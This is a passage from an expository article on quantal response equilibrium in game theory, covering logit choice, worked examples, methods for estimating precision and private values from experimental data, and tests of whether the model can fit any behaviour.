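At a precision of zero, utility has no effect and the player chooses at random. As precision goes to infinity, the probability of any mistake goes to zero, however small the loss, and the player best responds. In between, mistakes with larger losses are rarer than those with smaller losses because it takes a larger random term to outweigh a larger loss. At a precision of 1.05, each extra unit of loss cuts the odds of a mistake by 65%.

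The derivation assumes that the random terms are independent and have the same distribution for every action. Under looser assumptions, quantal response models can fit any behaviour in any game, as Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) show in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*.

### Allowing for other people's mistakes

In a game, the expected utility of an action depends on what the other players do, and they make mistakes too. In a quantal response equilibrium (QRE), every player follows the choice rule, and everyone's expected utilities are correct given how often the others actually choose each action. With the logit rule, this means that for every player *i* and action *j*,

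$$p_{ij}=\frac{e^{\lambda u_{ij}(p)}}{\sum_k e^{\lambda u_{ik}(p)}},$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability that player *i* chooses action *j*, and $u_{ij}(p)$ is that action's expected utility when the others choose with the probabilities in *p*. The same probabilities appear on both sides, so the equations have to hold all at once.

Goeree and colleagues discuss a prisoner's dilemma in which two players each get 8 if both cooperate and 3.5 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets nothing. A player gets 2 more by defecting if the other cooperates and 3.5 more if the other defects, so in the Nash equilibrium both players defect.

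Suppose both players follow the logit rule with a precision of 0.4. If each expected the other to cooperate half the time, cooperating would lower a player's payoff by 2.75 on average, and each would cooperate 25% of the time, so their expectations would be wrong. If they expected 25% instead, cooperating would lower the payoff by about 3.13, and they would cooperate 22% of the time. Repeating the calculation changes this rate very little, and it settles at 22%, which is the QRE.

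In an experiment with these payoffs, people cooperated in 20–25% of the later rounds. The match is only weak evidence for the model, because a different precision would have given a different rate and some people may have cooperated out of goodwill.

McKelvey and Palfrey proved that a QRE always exists and that logit equilibria approach Nash equilibria as precision goes to infinity, though not every Nash equilibrium can be reached this way. In almost all games, following the logit equilibrium as precision rises from zero leads to one particular Nash equilibrium. This offers a way to choose among several Nash equilibria, although real players may not reach the same one.

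Small mistakes can have large effects when players respond to each other's mistakes. In an experiment on price competition that Goeree and colleagues describe, two sellers each chose a price between 60 and 160. The cheaper seller sold one unit. The other had to match the lower price and sold only 0.2 units in one version of the experiment and 0.8 in the other. In both versions, each seller gains by slightly undercutting the other, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to charge 60.

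When the fraction is 0.8, however, a seller who prices too high and is undercut loses little. Other sellers can then earn more by raising their own prices, which further reduces the loss from pricing high. With a precision estimated from an earlier experiment on a different game, the logit equilibrium gives average prices of 78 when the fraction is 0.2 and 128 when it is 0.8. The observed averages were about 68 and 121. An analyst who only added random errors to the Nash price of 60 would have predicted the same prices in both versions.

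### Does a player's own payoff matter?

In a mixed Nash equilibrium, as in the small game, a player's probabilities depend only on the other player's payoffs. Jack Ochs, an experimental economist, tested this in 1995 with three versions of matching pennies. In the table, the row player's payoff comes first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | X, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Down** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Ochs set X to 1, 4 or 9. The column player wants to go Right when the row player goes Up and Left when the row player goes Down, and gains equally from either. The row player has to go Up half the time to keep the column player indifferent, whatever X is. The column player has to go Right with probability X/(X + 1) to keep the row player indifferent. Raising X should therefore change the column player's behaviour but not the row player's.

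The logit equilibrium gives a different answer. The table compares the two, using a precision of 1 for illustration.

| X | Up, Nash | Up, logit | Right, Nash | Right, logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 50% | 72% | 80% | 61% |
| 9 | 50% | 89% | 90% | 69% |

When X rises, Up becomes more attractive and the row player chooses it more often. The column player responds by choosing Right more often, which reduces the advantage of Up but cannot remove it. If Up had no advantage, the row player would go back to choosing it half the time, and the column player would no longer have a reason to favour Right.

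Ochs's participants behaved more like quantal response players than like Nash players. Sixteen people played each version for 56 to 64 rounds, with random rematching. The row players chose Up more often when X was higher, but Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, found that this effect was smaller than in the logit equilibrium they fitted to the data. The row players behaved as if the high payoff was worth less to them than its face value.

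Risk aversion could explain this. Allowing for it in three sets of matching-pennies experiments gave almost the same estimated degree of risk aversion each time. At that degree, a payoff of 9 is worth only about 3.5 times as much as a payoff of 1. Ochs had tried to rule out risk aversion by paying people in lottery tickets, each of which added equally to the chance of winning a prize, but the estimates suggest this did not work.

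They also ran a game designed to separate risk aversion from mistakes. Each player chose between a safe action that paid 160 or 200 and a risky one that paid 10 or 370. If players care only about average payoffs, the column player chooses the risky action at least half the time in every QRE, whatever the precision or the distribution of the random terms. Column players actually chose it 35% of the time, so mistakes alone cannot explain their behaviour.

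### Running the model backwards

A player's own payoff affects how they behave, so their behaviour contains information about that payoff. In the small game, the row players went Up 11% of the time. The Nash calculation did not use this frequency, but under the logit rule it shows how much worse Up was than Down.

With the column players going Left in 68% of rounds, Up earned 0.68*x* a round on average and Down earned 9.32. Noti uses a precision of 1.05 for these data, so

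$$\ln\frac{0.11}{0.89}=1.05\,(0.68x-9.32).$$

The left side is −2.09. Dividing it by 1.05 gives −1.99, so Up was worth about 7.33 a round, 1.99 less than Down. Dividing 7.33 by 0.68 gives an *x* of about 10.8. The true value is 10, and the Nash estimate was 13.7.

Writing $p_U$ and $p_L$ for the frequencies of Up and Left, Noti's general formula becomes, for this game,

$$\hat{x}=\frac{10-p_L}{p_L}+\frac{1}{\lambda p_L}\ln\frac{p_U}{1-p_U}.$$

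The first term is the Nash estimate. The second corrects for how often the row player chose Up. It is zero if the player chose Up half the time, negative if less often and positive if more often. Here it is −2.9.

The estimate is still 0.8 too high because the row players chose Up in 11% of rounds, while the model predicts 6.6% with *x* at 10 and a precision of 1.05. An analyst using the model therefore infers that Up was a better action than it was.

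The formula fails if the player never chose Up, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Under the logit rule, every action has some chance of being played, so a long enough record would include Up. Until then, the analyst can only set a lower limit in advance. Noti restricts all estimates to between 0 and 22, the range of payoffs in the experiment.

### The error from assuming a Nash equilibrium

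The same formula gives the error an analyst makes by treating a player who follows the logit rule as a Nash player. It is the Nash estimate minus the true value:

$$\text{error}=-\frac{1}{\lambda p_L}\ln\frac{p_U}{1-p_U}.$$

With the observed frequencies and a precision of 1.05, the error is about 2.9. More data does not remove this error, because the formula gives zero only if the player's true probability of going Up is exactly one half.

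An analyst who assumes a Nash equilibrium overestimates the payoff from an action that players rarely choose. If the row players had gone Up in 89% of rounds instead of 11%, the estimate would have been 2.9 too low. The error is also larger when the column player rarely goes Left. The payoff *x* matters only when the column player goes Left, so the rarer Left is, the larger the difference in *x* implied by a given difference in expected payoff between Up and Down. If the column player had gone Left half as often and the row players had still gone Up in 11% of rounds, the error would have doubled.

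Making the row player more precise does not by itself shrink the error. λ is in the denominator, but a more precise player also goes Up less often, and the two changes cancel. With *x* at 10 and the column player going Left 68% of the time, Up is worse than Down by 2.52 a round, so the Nash estimate is too high by 2.52 ÷ 0.68, or 3.7, however precise the row player is. The error shrinks only if the column player goes Left more often, until Up is nearly as good as Down. This happens when both players become more precise and the QRE approaches the game's Nash equilibrium.

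### What sets the scale?

The estimate of 10.8 depends on the precision of 1.05. The same frequencies imply quite different values of *x* at other precisions.

| Precision | Estimate of x |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.6 |
| 0.83 | 10.0 |
| 1.05 | 10.8 |
| 2 | 12.2 |
| Infinite | 13.7 |

Noti got 1.05 by fitting the model to all 12 games in the experiment, with every payoff known. This was a reasonable way to test the method, since the same number had to be used for every game. But an analyst with field data has no set of games in which every payoff is known.

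The difficulty is that choices depend only on precision multiplied by differences in utility. A player with a precision of 1 who loses 2 by going Up behaves the same as one with a precision of 0.1 who loses 20. Bland and Turocy (2024), in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*, prove more generally that if every payoff in a game doubles and precision halves, the equilibrium probabilities stay the same. Precision therefore has units, and a precision of 1.05 with payoffs in dollars is the same as 0.0105 with payoffs in cents.

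To separate the two, the analyst needs either some known payoffs or an estimate of precision from elsewhere. Known payoffs are enough if the opponents' behaviour varies. Suppose that in another set of rounds the column player went Left 90% of the time, and the row player responded by going Up 65% of the time. The analyst would then have two equations:

$$-2.09=\lambda(0.68x-9.32),\qquad 0.62=\lambda(0.90x-9.10).$$

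Solving the equations gives a precision of 1.05 and an *x* of 10.8. This works because the payoffs of 9 and 10 from Down are known and set the scale. With only the first set of rounds, the analyst would have one equation and two unknowns.

In auctions, prices can play the same role. If a higher bid would bring an advertiser ten more clicks and cost $20 more, the difference in utility between the two bids is ten times the value of a click, minus $20. The frequencies of those two bids give one equation in the value and the precision. A third bid gives another, as long as its extra clicks come at a different price per click.

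Using a precision from another setting is riskier. It worked fairly well in the price competition experiment, but Goeree and colleagues warn in their 2018 primer that there is no general reason to expect a precision that fits one experiment to fit another with different people and a different method of payment.

Changing the stakes can also distort the estimates. If precision is fixed, the model predicts that players become more accurate when all the payoffs are scaled up. McKelvey, Weber and Palfrey (1999), in *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior*, tested this prediction in two-by-two games and found little support for it. Suppose all the payoffs in the small game were ten times as large, with *x* at 100, and people still went Up 11% of the time and Left 68%. An analyst who used the old precision of 1.05 would estimate *x* at 134, almost as far off as the Nash estimate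 of 137. Dividing the precision by ten would bring the estimate to 108.

The Luce rule, named after the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, makes choices depend on the ratio of expected payoffs instead of their difference. The odds of one action against another are the ratio of their expected payoffs raised to the power λ, so doubling every payoff leaves the odds unchanged. Goeree and colleagues apply the rule to an experiment in which two people took turns deciding whether to end a game, while the amounts at stake doubled with each turn. At the last turn, a player could take $3.20 or pass and receive $1.60, and a quarter of players passed. With λ fitted to the whole experiment, the Luce rule predicts that 31% would pass. Generosity may also have led some players to pass, since passing raised the other player's payment from 80 cents to $6.40.

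The Luce rule works only with positive payoffs. Adding the same amount to every payoff changes the predicted choices, even though the addition gives players no new reason to prefer one action to another. An analyst who used the rule to infer *x* would still need to know λ.

People may also differ in precision. McKelvey, Weber and Palfrey found that their data fitted significantly better when they allowed for this. These differences can bias an estimate based on pooled frequencies. Suppose *x* is 10 and half the row players have a precision of 1.54 and the other half 0.55. Against a column player who goes Left 68% of the time, the more precise players go Up in 2% of rounds and the others in 20%. Their average precision is 1.05 and together they go Up in 11% of rounds, so an analyst who pools them gets the same estimate of 10.8 as before. Differences between players could account for the whole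 error in the small game, but an analyst cannot tell from the pooled frequencies alone whether they do.

If analysts do not already have a value for the precision, they usually estimate it by maximum likelihood, choosing the value that makes the observed actions most probable. They can calculate those probabilities either by solving for the equilibrium at each candidate precision or by taking the opponents' behaviour from the data.

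## Should the analyst solve for the equilibrium or use the observed frequencies?

The two ways of fitting a quantal response model by maximum likelihood differ in where the probabilities come from. The equilibrium-solving method takes them from the QRE:

1. Choose a candidate precision.
2. Solve for the QRE at that precision.
3. Calculate how probable the observed actions would be if everyone chose with the equilibrium probabilities.
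4. Repeat for other candidates and keep the one that makes the actions most probable.

The empirical-payoff method never solves for an equilibrium:

1. Count how often each player chose each action.
2. Use these frequencies to calculate what each action earned on average against the opponents.
3. For each candidate precision, apply the logit rule to these fixed payoffs and calculate how probable the observed actions would be.
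4. Keep the candidate that makes them most probable.

The empirical-payoff method treats each player's problem as a single-person choice among actions with known average payoffs. Either method can also estimate an unknown private value by trying candidate values as well as candidate precisions.

### A worked example

Suppose a row player and a column player each choose High or Low. Each gets 2 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low, and nothing if their choices differ. In 100 invented rounds, the row player chose High 90 times and the column player chose it 60 times.

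To solve for the equilibrium, note that the two players have the same payoffs and the same precision, so in the QRE both choose High with the same probability *q*. High then earns 2*q* on average and Low earns 1 − *q*, which gives

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q}=\lambda\,(3q-1).$$

The table shows the solution at three precisions, along with the log probability of the observed choices at each. A log probability closer to zero means a better fit.

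| Precision | High, both players | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 60% | −122.7 |
| 0.88 | 75% | −112.5 |
| 1.20 | 88% | −124.2 |

The best fit is at 0.88, where *q* equals the players' average frequency of 75%.

With the empirical-payoff method, the analyst calculates that High earned the row player 0.8 more than Low, because the column player chose High 60% of the time. High earned the column player 1.7 more than Low, because the row player chose High 90% of the time. The column player therefore had the stronger reason to choose High but chose it less often. Fitted separately, the row player's choices give a precision of 2.75 and the column player's give 0.24. The single precision that best fits both is 0.60.

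At that precision, the logit rule predicts High 62% of the time for the row player and 73% for the column player. The analyst calculated the payoffs using frequencies of 90% and 60%, and the method does not require the predictions to match them.

Whether the two methods agree depends on how the 150 choices of High are split between the players.

| Row player's Highs | Column player's Highs | Precision, equilibrium-solving | Precision, empirical-payoff |
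|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 75 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 80 | 70 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 90 | 60 | 0.88 | 0.60 |

If each player chose High 75 times, the observed frequencies are exactly a QRE, and Bland and Turocy prove that the methods always agree in that case. Counts of 80 and 70 could easily arise by chance if both players had a 75% chance of choosing High, but the methods would give different estimates. Counts of 90 and 60 are very unlikely under that equilibrium, so they put the model itself in doubt.

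The choice of method also affects the inferred payoffs. Suppose the analyst knows that the precision is 0.88 but not the players' payoff when both choose High. From the counts of 90 and 60, the equilibrium-solving method gives a payoff of 2.0 and the empirical-payoff method gives 1.7.

The empirical-payoff estimate of precision can also be the higher one. If High paid 2 more than Low when the other player chose High, and 4 more when the other chose Low, solving for the equilibrium would give an estimate of 0.44 from the same counts, and using the observed frequencies would give 0.47.

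### The small game again

Noti's formula for *x* in the small game applies the empirical-payoff method to one player. It uses the column player's observed frequency of Left, 68%, and does not depend on why the player chose it that often. With a precision of 1.05, it gave an *x* of 10.8.

To solve for the equilibrium, the analyst also needs the column player's payoffs, which are 8 at Up-Left, 18 at Up-Right, 9 at Down-Left and 8 at Down-Right. At the same precision of 1.05, the row player goes Up 5.7% of the time and the column player goes Left 60% of the time in the best-fitting equilibrium. The resulting estimate of *x* is 11.3, compared with a true value of 10.

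The equilibrium-solving estimate is worse here because the model fits the column players badly. Against a row player who played Up 11% of the time, Right earned slightly more than Left, yet the column players played Left in 68% of rounds. The equilibrium has to fit both players at once, so the poor fit to the column players changes the estimate of the row player's payoff.

These two estimates use the same choice rule and precision, and differ by 0.5 only because the analyst calculates payoffs differently. The Nash estimate of 13.7 also used the observed 68%, so the drop from 13.7 to 10.8 came entirely from allowing for mistakes. In this session, allowing for mistakes mattered much more than the choice between observed and equilibrium frequencies.

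### Two-step estimation

Economists first used observed frequencies in this way to study individual decisions over time. The value of an action today depends on what the person will choose later, so an analyst would ordinarily have to work out the best future plan at every candidate parameter. Hotz and Miller (1993), in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*, avoided this by estimating from the sample how often people in each situation make each choice, and using those frequencies to calculate the expected future utility of today's options. They proved that the estimates converge on the true parameters as the sample grows, and illustrated the method with parents' decisions about contraception, using data from the National Fertility Survey.

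The same two steps work for games if other players' choices take the place of one's own future choices. *Estimating Static Models of Strategic Interactions* (Bajari, Hong and colleagues, 2010) developed this approach for games in which each player chooses once without knowing everything about the others. The analyst first estimates how often each player takes each action in given circumstances, then estimates payoffs as if each player faced a one-person decision.

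Bland and Turocy credit the published version of Bajari and Hortacsu's study of auction experiments with bringing the idea to quantal response models. The reasoning is that players in a QRE have correct beliefs about each other, so their beliefs match the equilibrium probabilities. The observed frequencies converge on those probabilities as data accumulate, and therefore also on the players' beliefs.

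This justification assumes the players are in a QRE. If everyone quantally responds to the others' actual choice probabilities, they are in one by definition. The empirical-payoff method therefore does not make a weaker assumption about behaviour than the equilibrium-solving method. It only allows the fitted probabilities to be inconsistent with one another in a finite sample.

### Bland and Turocy's comparison

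Bland and Turocy applied both methods to the same data from several games. One was the small game with *x* at 10, for which the economists Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura had reported overall frequencies of 7.9% for Up and 69.0% for Left. Solving for the equilibrium gave a precision of 1.23, and using the frequencies gave 1.07. The equilibrium method fit the data more closely.

The difference was much larger in Ochs's matching pennies game with X set to 4. McKelvey and Palfrey had divided the rounds into four blocks and fitted each one by solving for the equilibrium. Bland and Turocy reproduced those estimates and added estimates based on empirical payoffs. Precision is in the units of McKelvey and Palfrey's rescaled payoffs.

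| Rounds | Up, observed | Left, observed | Precision, equilibrium-solving | Precision, empirical-payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 52.7% | 36.6% | 1.86 | 1.01 |
| 17–32 | 57.3% | 39.3% | 1.57 | 1.52 |
| 33–48 | 61.0% | 30.2% | 3.31 | 3.34 |
| 49–52 | 45.5% | 28.5% | Infinite | 0 |

The players in the last block had reached the Nash equilibrium of 50% Up and 20% Left according to one method, but were choosing at random according to the other.

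The column player in this game does better with Left whenever the row player goes Up less than half the time. In the last block Up fell to 45.5%, so Left was the better action, but the column players chose it only 28.5% of the time. The row players would have earned more from Up, so each side chose its worse action more than half the time. The logit rule cannot produce this at any positive precision, so the best-fitting precision is zero when the payoffs are held fixed. The same would happen for any frequencies with Up below 50% and Left between 20% and 50%, even if they were almost exactly the Nash frequencies.

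The block has only four rounds, so neither estimate should be taken literally. But random choice describes the play less well, because it predicts that the column players go Left half the time.

As the example also shows, the empirical-payoff method is most fragile in a mixed equilibrium. Players are nearly indifferent there, so a small change in one player's frequencies can reverse which action looks better for the other. If row players choose Up 52% of the time, a sample of 100 choices has almost a one-in-three chance of containing fewer than 50 Ups.

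To measure the effect of sampling error alone, Bland and Turocy simulated first-price auctions in which the bidders were in a QRE. Each of the two bidders had one of six possible values and bid a whole number from 0 to 6. The values ran from 0 to 11 in one version and from 0 to 12 in the other. For each true precision, they generated 200 samples, each with 40 bids per value. The table gives the median estimates.

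| True precision | Equilibrium-solving, low values | Empirical-payoff, low values | Equilibrium-solving, high values | Empirical-payoff, high values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.99 | 1.94 | 2.01 | 1.93 |
| 4 | 3.97 | 3.83 | 4.05 | 3.84 |
| 8 | 8.10 | 7.39 | 7.95 | 7.49 |
| 16 | 16.10 | 12.90 | 16.20 | 15.02 |

The empirical-payoff estimate was the lower of the two in at least 84% of samples in every version. At a true precision of 16, an analyst using this estimate might conclude that bidders with low values were less precise than those with high values, when they were equally precise.

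A second set of simulations is more relevant to inferring what people want. The simulated bidders got an extra utility of 1 from winning, on top of their profit, and each method was used to estimate that amount along with the precision. Solving for the equilibrium gave median estimates between 0.99 and 1.01. Using empirical payoffs was nearly as accurate, and its worst median was 0.96, in the low-value auctions with a precision of 16. In those auctions, sampling error lowered the estimated precision by a fifth but the estimated preference by only about 4%.

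These simulations favour the equilibrium-solving method in one respect, because the simulated bidders follow exactly the model it imposes. The results show how well the method uses the data when that model is right. Imposing the equilibrium conditions can make the estimates less accurate when the model is wrong, as it seems to be for the column players in the small game.

Bland and Turocy published a later version in *Games and Economic Behavior* in 2025 that centres on the same comparison. In *Application*, a chapter of an online textbook, Bland writes that he used the empirical-payoff method in his 2019 paper but now solves for the equilibrium, because the shortcut can give unreliable results.

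### How hard is it to solve for the equilibrium?

Analysts adopted the empirical-payoff method mainly to save computing time. In 2019, the economist Yves Breitmoser wrote that solving for the equilibrium in his auction model was "not yet possible using regular computers".

The simplest way to look for a QRE is to repeat the calculation until the probabilities settle, as with the prisoner's dilemma. But Bland warns in *Computing Quantal Response Equilibrium* that they do not always settle. A more reliable algorithm starts at a precision of zero, where the solution is known because everyone chooses at random. It then follows the curve of equilibria as precision changes, predicting each point from the curve's direction and correcting the prediction before moving on. Once the algorithm has traced the curve, finding the point that best fits the data takes almost no extra computation.

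Bland and Turocy used this algorithm to trace the equilibria of a two-bidder auction with 50 possible values and 100 possible bids in about 20 minutes on an ordinary computer. They conclude that computing time is rarely, if ever, a good reason to use the shortcut in two-player games. Gambit, a software package for game theory, offers both methods, but according to its documentation, the faster one usually gives systematically different estimates.

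Games with many players remain harder to solve because the program has to evaluate every combination of actions, and ten players with ten actions each have ten billion combinations. The structure of some games, including first-price auctions, allows much faster calculation. For other games, Bland and Turocy suggest an approximation that treats the game as a set of two-player interactions and takes the remaining players' behaviour from the data. This would keep some of the strategic information that the empirical-payoff method discards.

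### Choosing among equilibria

Faster computers do not remove the problem of multiple equilibria. The High–Low game has one QRE at low precision but three above a precision of about 3.1, including one in which both players usually choose Low. The curve that starts from random choice leads only to the equilibrium in which both usually choose High.

Bland (2026), in *Approximate computation and estimation of quantal response equilibrium through simulation*, shows how solving for the equilibrium can produce a wrong estimate. In an asymmetric game of chicken, some equilibria lie on a separate curve that the standard algorithm cannot reach unless it already has a point on it. Bland searched for the best fit to invented data from four starting points. Three searches gave a precision of about 0.43, while the fourth got stuck on the wrong curve and gave 3.17. Comparing the searches exposed the error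 because the fourth fitted the data far worse, but an analyst who ran only one search could have reported the wrong estimate. Bland also describes a sampling method that lets searches move between curves.

The empirical-payoff method does not require the analyst to choose an equilibrium, so it gives a single precision estimate of 0.27 for the same data, though being unique does not make the estimate more accurate.

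Using the observed frequencies also requires less information. An analyst who wants to estimate one advertiser's private value can calculate the clicks and costs of each possible bid from the other advertisers' recorded bids. To solve for the equilibrium, the analyst would have to estimate every advertiser's value at the same time, and a poor model of one advertiser could distort the estimates for the rest.

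### When the frequencies mislead

Sampling error shrinks as the record grows, so it matters less to a search company with hundreds of thousands of auctions than to an experimenter with 100 rounds. But a longer record does not help if it combines groups that behaved differently.

Suppose that in half the sessions of the High–Low game both players always choose High, and in the other half both always choose Low. Everyone best responds perfectly. But in the pooled data each player chooses High half the time, and against such an opponent High would earn 0.5 more per round than Low. Players seem to have ignored this advantage, so the estimated precision is zero.

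Solving for the equilibrium does not avoid the error, because it also gives a precision of zero at the pooled frequencies. The remedy for either method is to analyse the sessions separately, or at least to separate the groups that played differently. But smaller samples have more sampling error, which particularly affects the empirical-payoff method. An analyst with many short sessions may have to accept either the error from pooling or the extra sampling error.

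Players' beliefs can also differ from the true frequencies. In the small game, suppose the row players thought the column players went Left 60% of the time instead of 68%. With a precision of 1.05, their choices would then imply an *x* of 12.3 instead of 10.8. The column player in the High–Low game might have chosen High only 60% of the time because of a mistaken belief about the row player rather than low precision.

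A QRE also requires correct beliefs, so this objection applies to both methods. The empirical-payoff method is easier to fix, because the analyst can replace the overall frequencies with the players' own estimates, as in Bajari and Hortacsu's model of learning bidders.

To forecast play under new rules, the analyst has to solve for an equilibrium with either method. The analyst can still avoid most of the computation by estimating the private values and the precision from the observed frequencies, then solving only once, under the new rules.

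But an estimate of precision from one method may not work in the other. In the High–Low game with counts of 90 and 60, the empirical-payoff precision was 0.60. With that value, the equilibrium formula gives a forecast that each player chooses High 63% of the time, but their average in the data was 75%. The forecast would be wrong even if the rules stayed the same. An analyst who plans to forecast with a QRE therefore has good reason to estimate the precision by solving for the equilibrium, or at least to check that the estimated parameters reproduce the observed behaviour.

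## Can quantal response explain any behaviour at all?

Nobody observes the random terms in a quantal response model, so an analyst who finds that the logit rule fits badly might try another distribution for them. Haile and colleagues proved that, without strong limits on this choice, a QRE can fit any behaviour.

### The theorem

The theorem covers any game with finitely many players and actions, and any frequencies in which every player uses every action at least occasionally. Whatever the payoffs, some random terms with an average of zero make those frequencies a QRE. This is true even if the analyst accepts either of these restrictions:

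- The random terms are independent across a player's actions, though their distributions may differ.
- The random terms have the same distribution for every action, though they may be correlated.

The theorem doesn't apply to the logit rule, which imposes independence and identical distributions together.

To prove this, Haile and colleagues calculate payoffs from the given frequencies, as in the empirical-payoff method, and then design random terms that produce each player's choices. Once they have done this for every player, everyone is responding to the others' actual frequencies, as a QRE requires.

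We can construct such terms for the small game. With *x* at 10, Down earned 9.32 a round and Up earned 6.80. The row player will still go Up 90% of the time if Down's random term is always zero and Up's is +3 in 90% of rounds and −27 in the other 10%, which averages zero. In nine rounds out of ten, Up then seems to be worth 9.80, so the player chooses it. Haile and colleagues show that smooth distributions can produce the same behaviour.

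Correlated terms work too. Suppose Down's term is equally likely to fall anywhere between −15 and 15. Up's term is 3 higher than Down's, unless that would take it above 15, in which case it is 27 lower. Both terms have the same distribution, but Up's is higher 90% of the time.

### What a good fit is worth

The same method can make a wrong private value fit the data perfectly. If *x* were 20, Up would earn 13.60 a round and be the better action. But if Up's random term were −5 in 89% of rounds and about +40 in the rest, the row player would still go Up in 11% of rounds, as observed. An analyst who is free to choose the random terms can therefore make any value of *x* fit, even with a longer record of the same game. The estimate of 10.8 depended on the logit assumption as well as on the data.

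Experimenters usually know the payoffs, so the theorem matters to them mainly when they test QRE. A good fit in one game is no evidence for QRE unless the analyst ruled out other behaviour in advance. Haile and colleagues say this is not a criticism of QRE itself.

The logit rule excludes some behaviour, and in games with many actions it can exclude a great deal. But Haile and colleagues give an example with three actions per player in which the rule can easily fit the data. One action is so unattractive that almost any model would predict it to be rare, which leaves only one frequency to match by adjusting the precision parameter. They recommend calculating the range of behaviour a model could have fitted before treating a good fit as a success.

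Analysts also have reason to doubt that the random terms are independent, since a player who misjudges one action will probably misjudge similar ones. Suppose an advertiser finds bids of $1 and $2 equally good and makes each half the time. The analyst then adds a bid of $2.01, which brings the same clicks at the same cost as $2. The logit rule gives each of the three bids a probability of one third, so the predicted share of bids around $2 rises from a half to two-thirds, even though the advertiser's options are effectively the same.

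### Better actions more often

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, replied to an early draft of the theorem. They accepted that QRE needs restrictions, but proposed placing them on players' behaviour instead of on the random terms. In a regular QRE, each player's choice rule satisfies four axioms:

- **Interiority:** every action has a positive probability.
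- **Continuity:** the probabilities change smoothly as expected payoffs change.
- **Responsiveness:** if an action's expected payoff rises and the others stay the same, the player chooses that action more often.
- **Monotonicity:** an action with a higher expected payoff is chosen more often than one with a lower expected payoff.

Monotonicity excludes the random terms constructed above, and it can exclude most of the possible outcomes of a game. In Ochs's matching pennies game with X set to 4, Up is the row player's better action if the column player goes Left more than 20% of the time. Left is the column player's better action if the row player goes Up less than half the time.

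| Up | Left | Consistent with monotonicity? |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 35% | Yes |
| 70% | 60% | No: Right is better for the column player, who chooses it less often |
| 40% | 35% | No: Up is better for the row player, who chooses it less often |
| 40% | 10% | No: Left is better for the column player, who chooses it less often |

The only remaining outcomes have Up played more than 50% of the time and Left between 20% and 50%, which is 15% of all possible combinations. Three of the four blocks of rounds that McKelvey and Palfrey analysed fall in this region, and the exception is the last block, which has only four rounds. In a similar game with a top payoff of 9, Goeree and colleagues calculate that a regular QRE allows one-sixth of the combinations. They also prove that raising the top payoff must make the row player choose Up more often, whatever the exact choice rule.

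Monotonicity holds if the random terms are interchangeable, meaning that swapping them between actions would not change their joint distribution. It can fail if some actions are much harder to judge than others. In an example adapted from Goeree and colleagues, three actions have expected payoffs of 1, 2 and 3, and the errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 10 for the first action and 0.1 for the other two. The worst action then looks best about 42% of the time, and the middle one almost never does. Goeree and colleagues knew of no systematic evidence that people behave like this.

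The axioms leave many choice rules open, including the logit rule. *Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games* (2025) gives a reason to prefer the logit rule. It proves that a theory of play leads to either Nash equilibrium or the logit QRE if the theory favours actions with higher expected payoffs and allows people who play two unrelated games to choose independently in each.

### Holding the errors fixed across games

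Analysts can also test QRE by comparing games and assuming that the random terms have the same distribution in each, which is called invariance. Random terms chosen to fit one game may then lead to absurd predictions about another. For example, if *x* were 9 instead of 10 and the column player's behaviour did not change, the random terms that had made the row player go Up 90% of the time would make the player never go Up, because a term of +3 would no longer make up the difference.

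With two actions, invariance means that a player cannot choose an action less often when its advantage over the other grows. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum, 2016) extends this to games with more actions, using the fact that a player with random terms chooses as if maximising $\sum_j p_ju_j-C(p)$, where $p_j$ is the probability of action *j*, $u_j$ is its expected payoff, and *C* depends only on the distribution of the random terms.

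Suppose a player chooses with probabilities *p* when the expected payoffs are *u*, and with *p′* when they are *u′*. Each set of probabilities must do at least as well as the other in its own game:

$$\sum_j p_ju_j-C(p)\ge\sum_j p'_ju_j-C(p'),\qquad \sum_j p'_ju'_j-C(p')\ge\sum_j p_ju'_j-C(p).$$

Adding the two inequalities cancels *C*, so the analyst doesn't need to know the distribution:

$$\sum_j (p'_j-p_j)(u'_j-u_j)\ge 0.$$

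Probability must move, on the whole, towards the actions whose payoffs rose most. Melo and colleagues apply this condition to every pair of games, and a similar one to longer sequences of games.

They tested it on 96 students who played card games with three actions. Two of the games differed only in the row player's payoff when both players chose card 1, which was 10 in one game and 20 in the other. The table gives the row players' choices and their expected payoffs, calculated from how often the column players chose each card.

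| Row player's card | Expected payoff, first game | Expected payoff, second game | Chosen, first game | Chosen, second game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.2 | 17.8 | 27.3% | 47.3% |
| 2 | 16.5 | 19.7 | 34.9% | 22.0% |
| Joker | 17.3 | 17.3 | 37.8% | 30.7% |

The payoff from card 2 rose most, because the column players chose card 1 more often in the second game. But the row players switched to card 1, the card whose payoff the experimenters had raised. The condition requires a sum of zero or more, but the sum here is about −0.09.

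One small violation could be due to chance, so Melo and colleagues combined 40 conditions from four games into a single test. The test rejected QRE, with a statistic of 68.2 against a critical value of 30.0. All the evidence against QRE came from the row players, the only players whose payoffs varied between games. Melo and colleagues also tested each of the 96 people separately and rejected quantal response for 29 of them at the 5% level.

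The individual results are weaker evidence for the model than they appear, because each person played only 10 or 20 rounds of each game and the test could easily have missed violations. The pooled rejection is also open to interpretation, since people who each follow a quantal response rule may not look like a single quantal responder when their data are combined. The test assumes invariance, a known utility function and a single equilibrium in the data, and it could reject the model if any of these assumptions fails. Risk aversion doesn't seem to explain the rejection, because allowing for it hardly changed the results.

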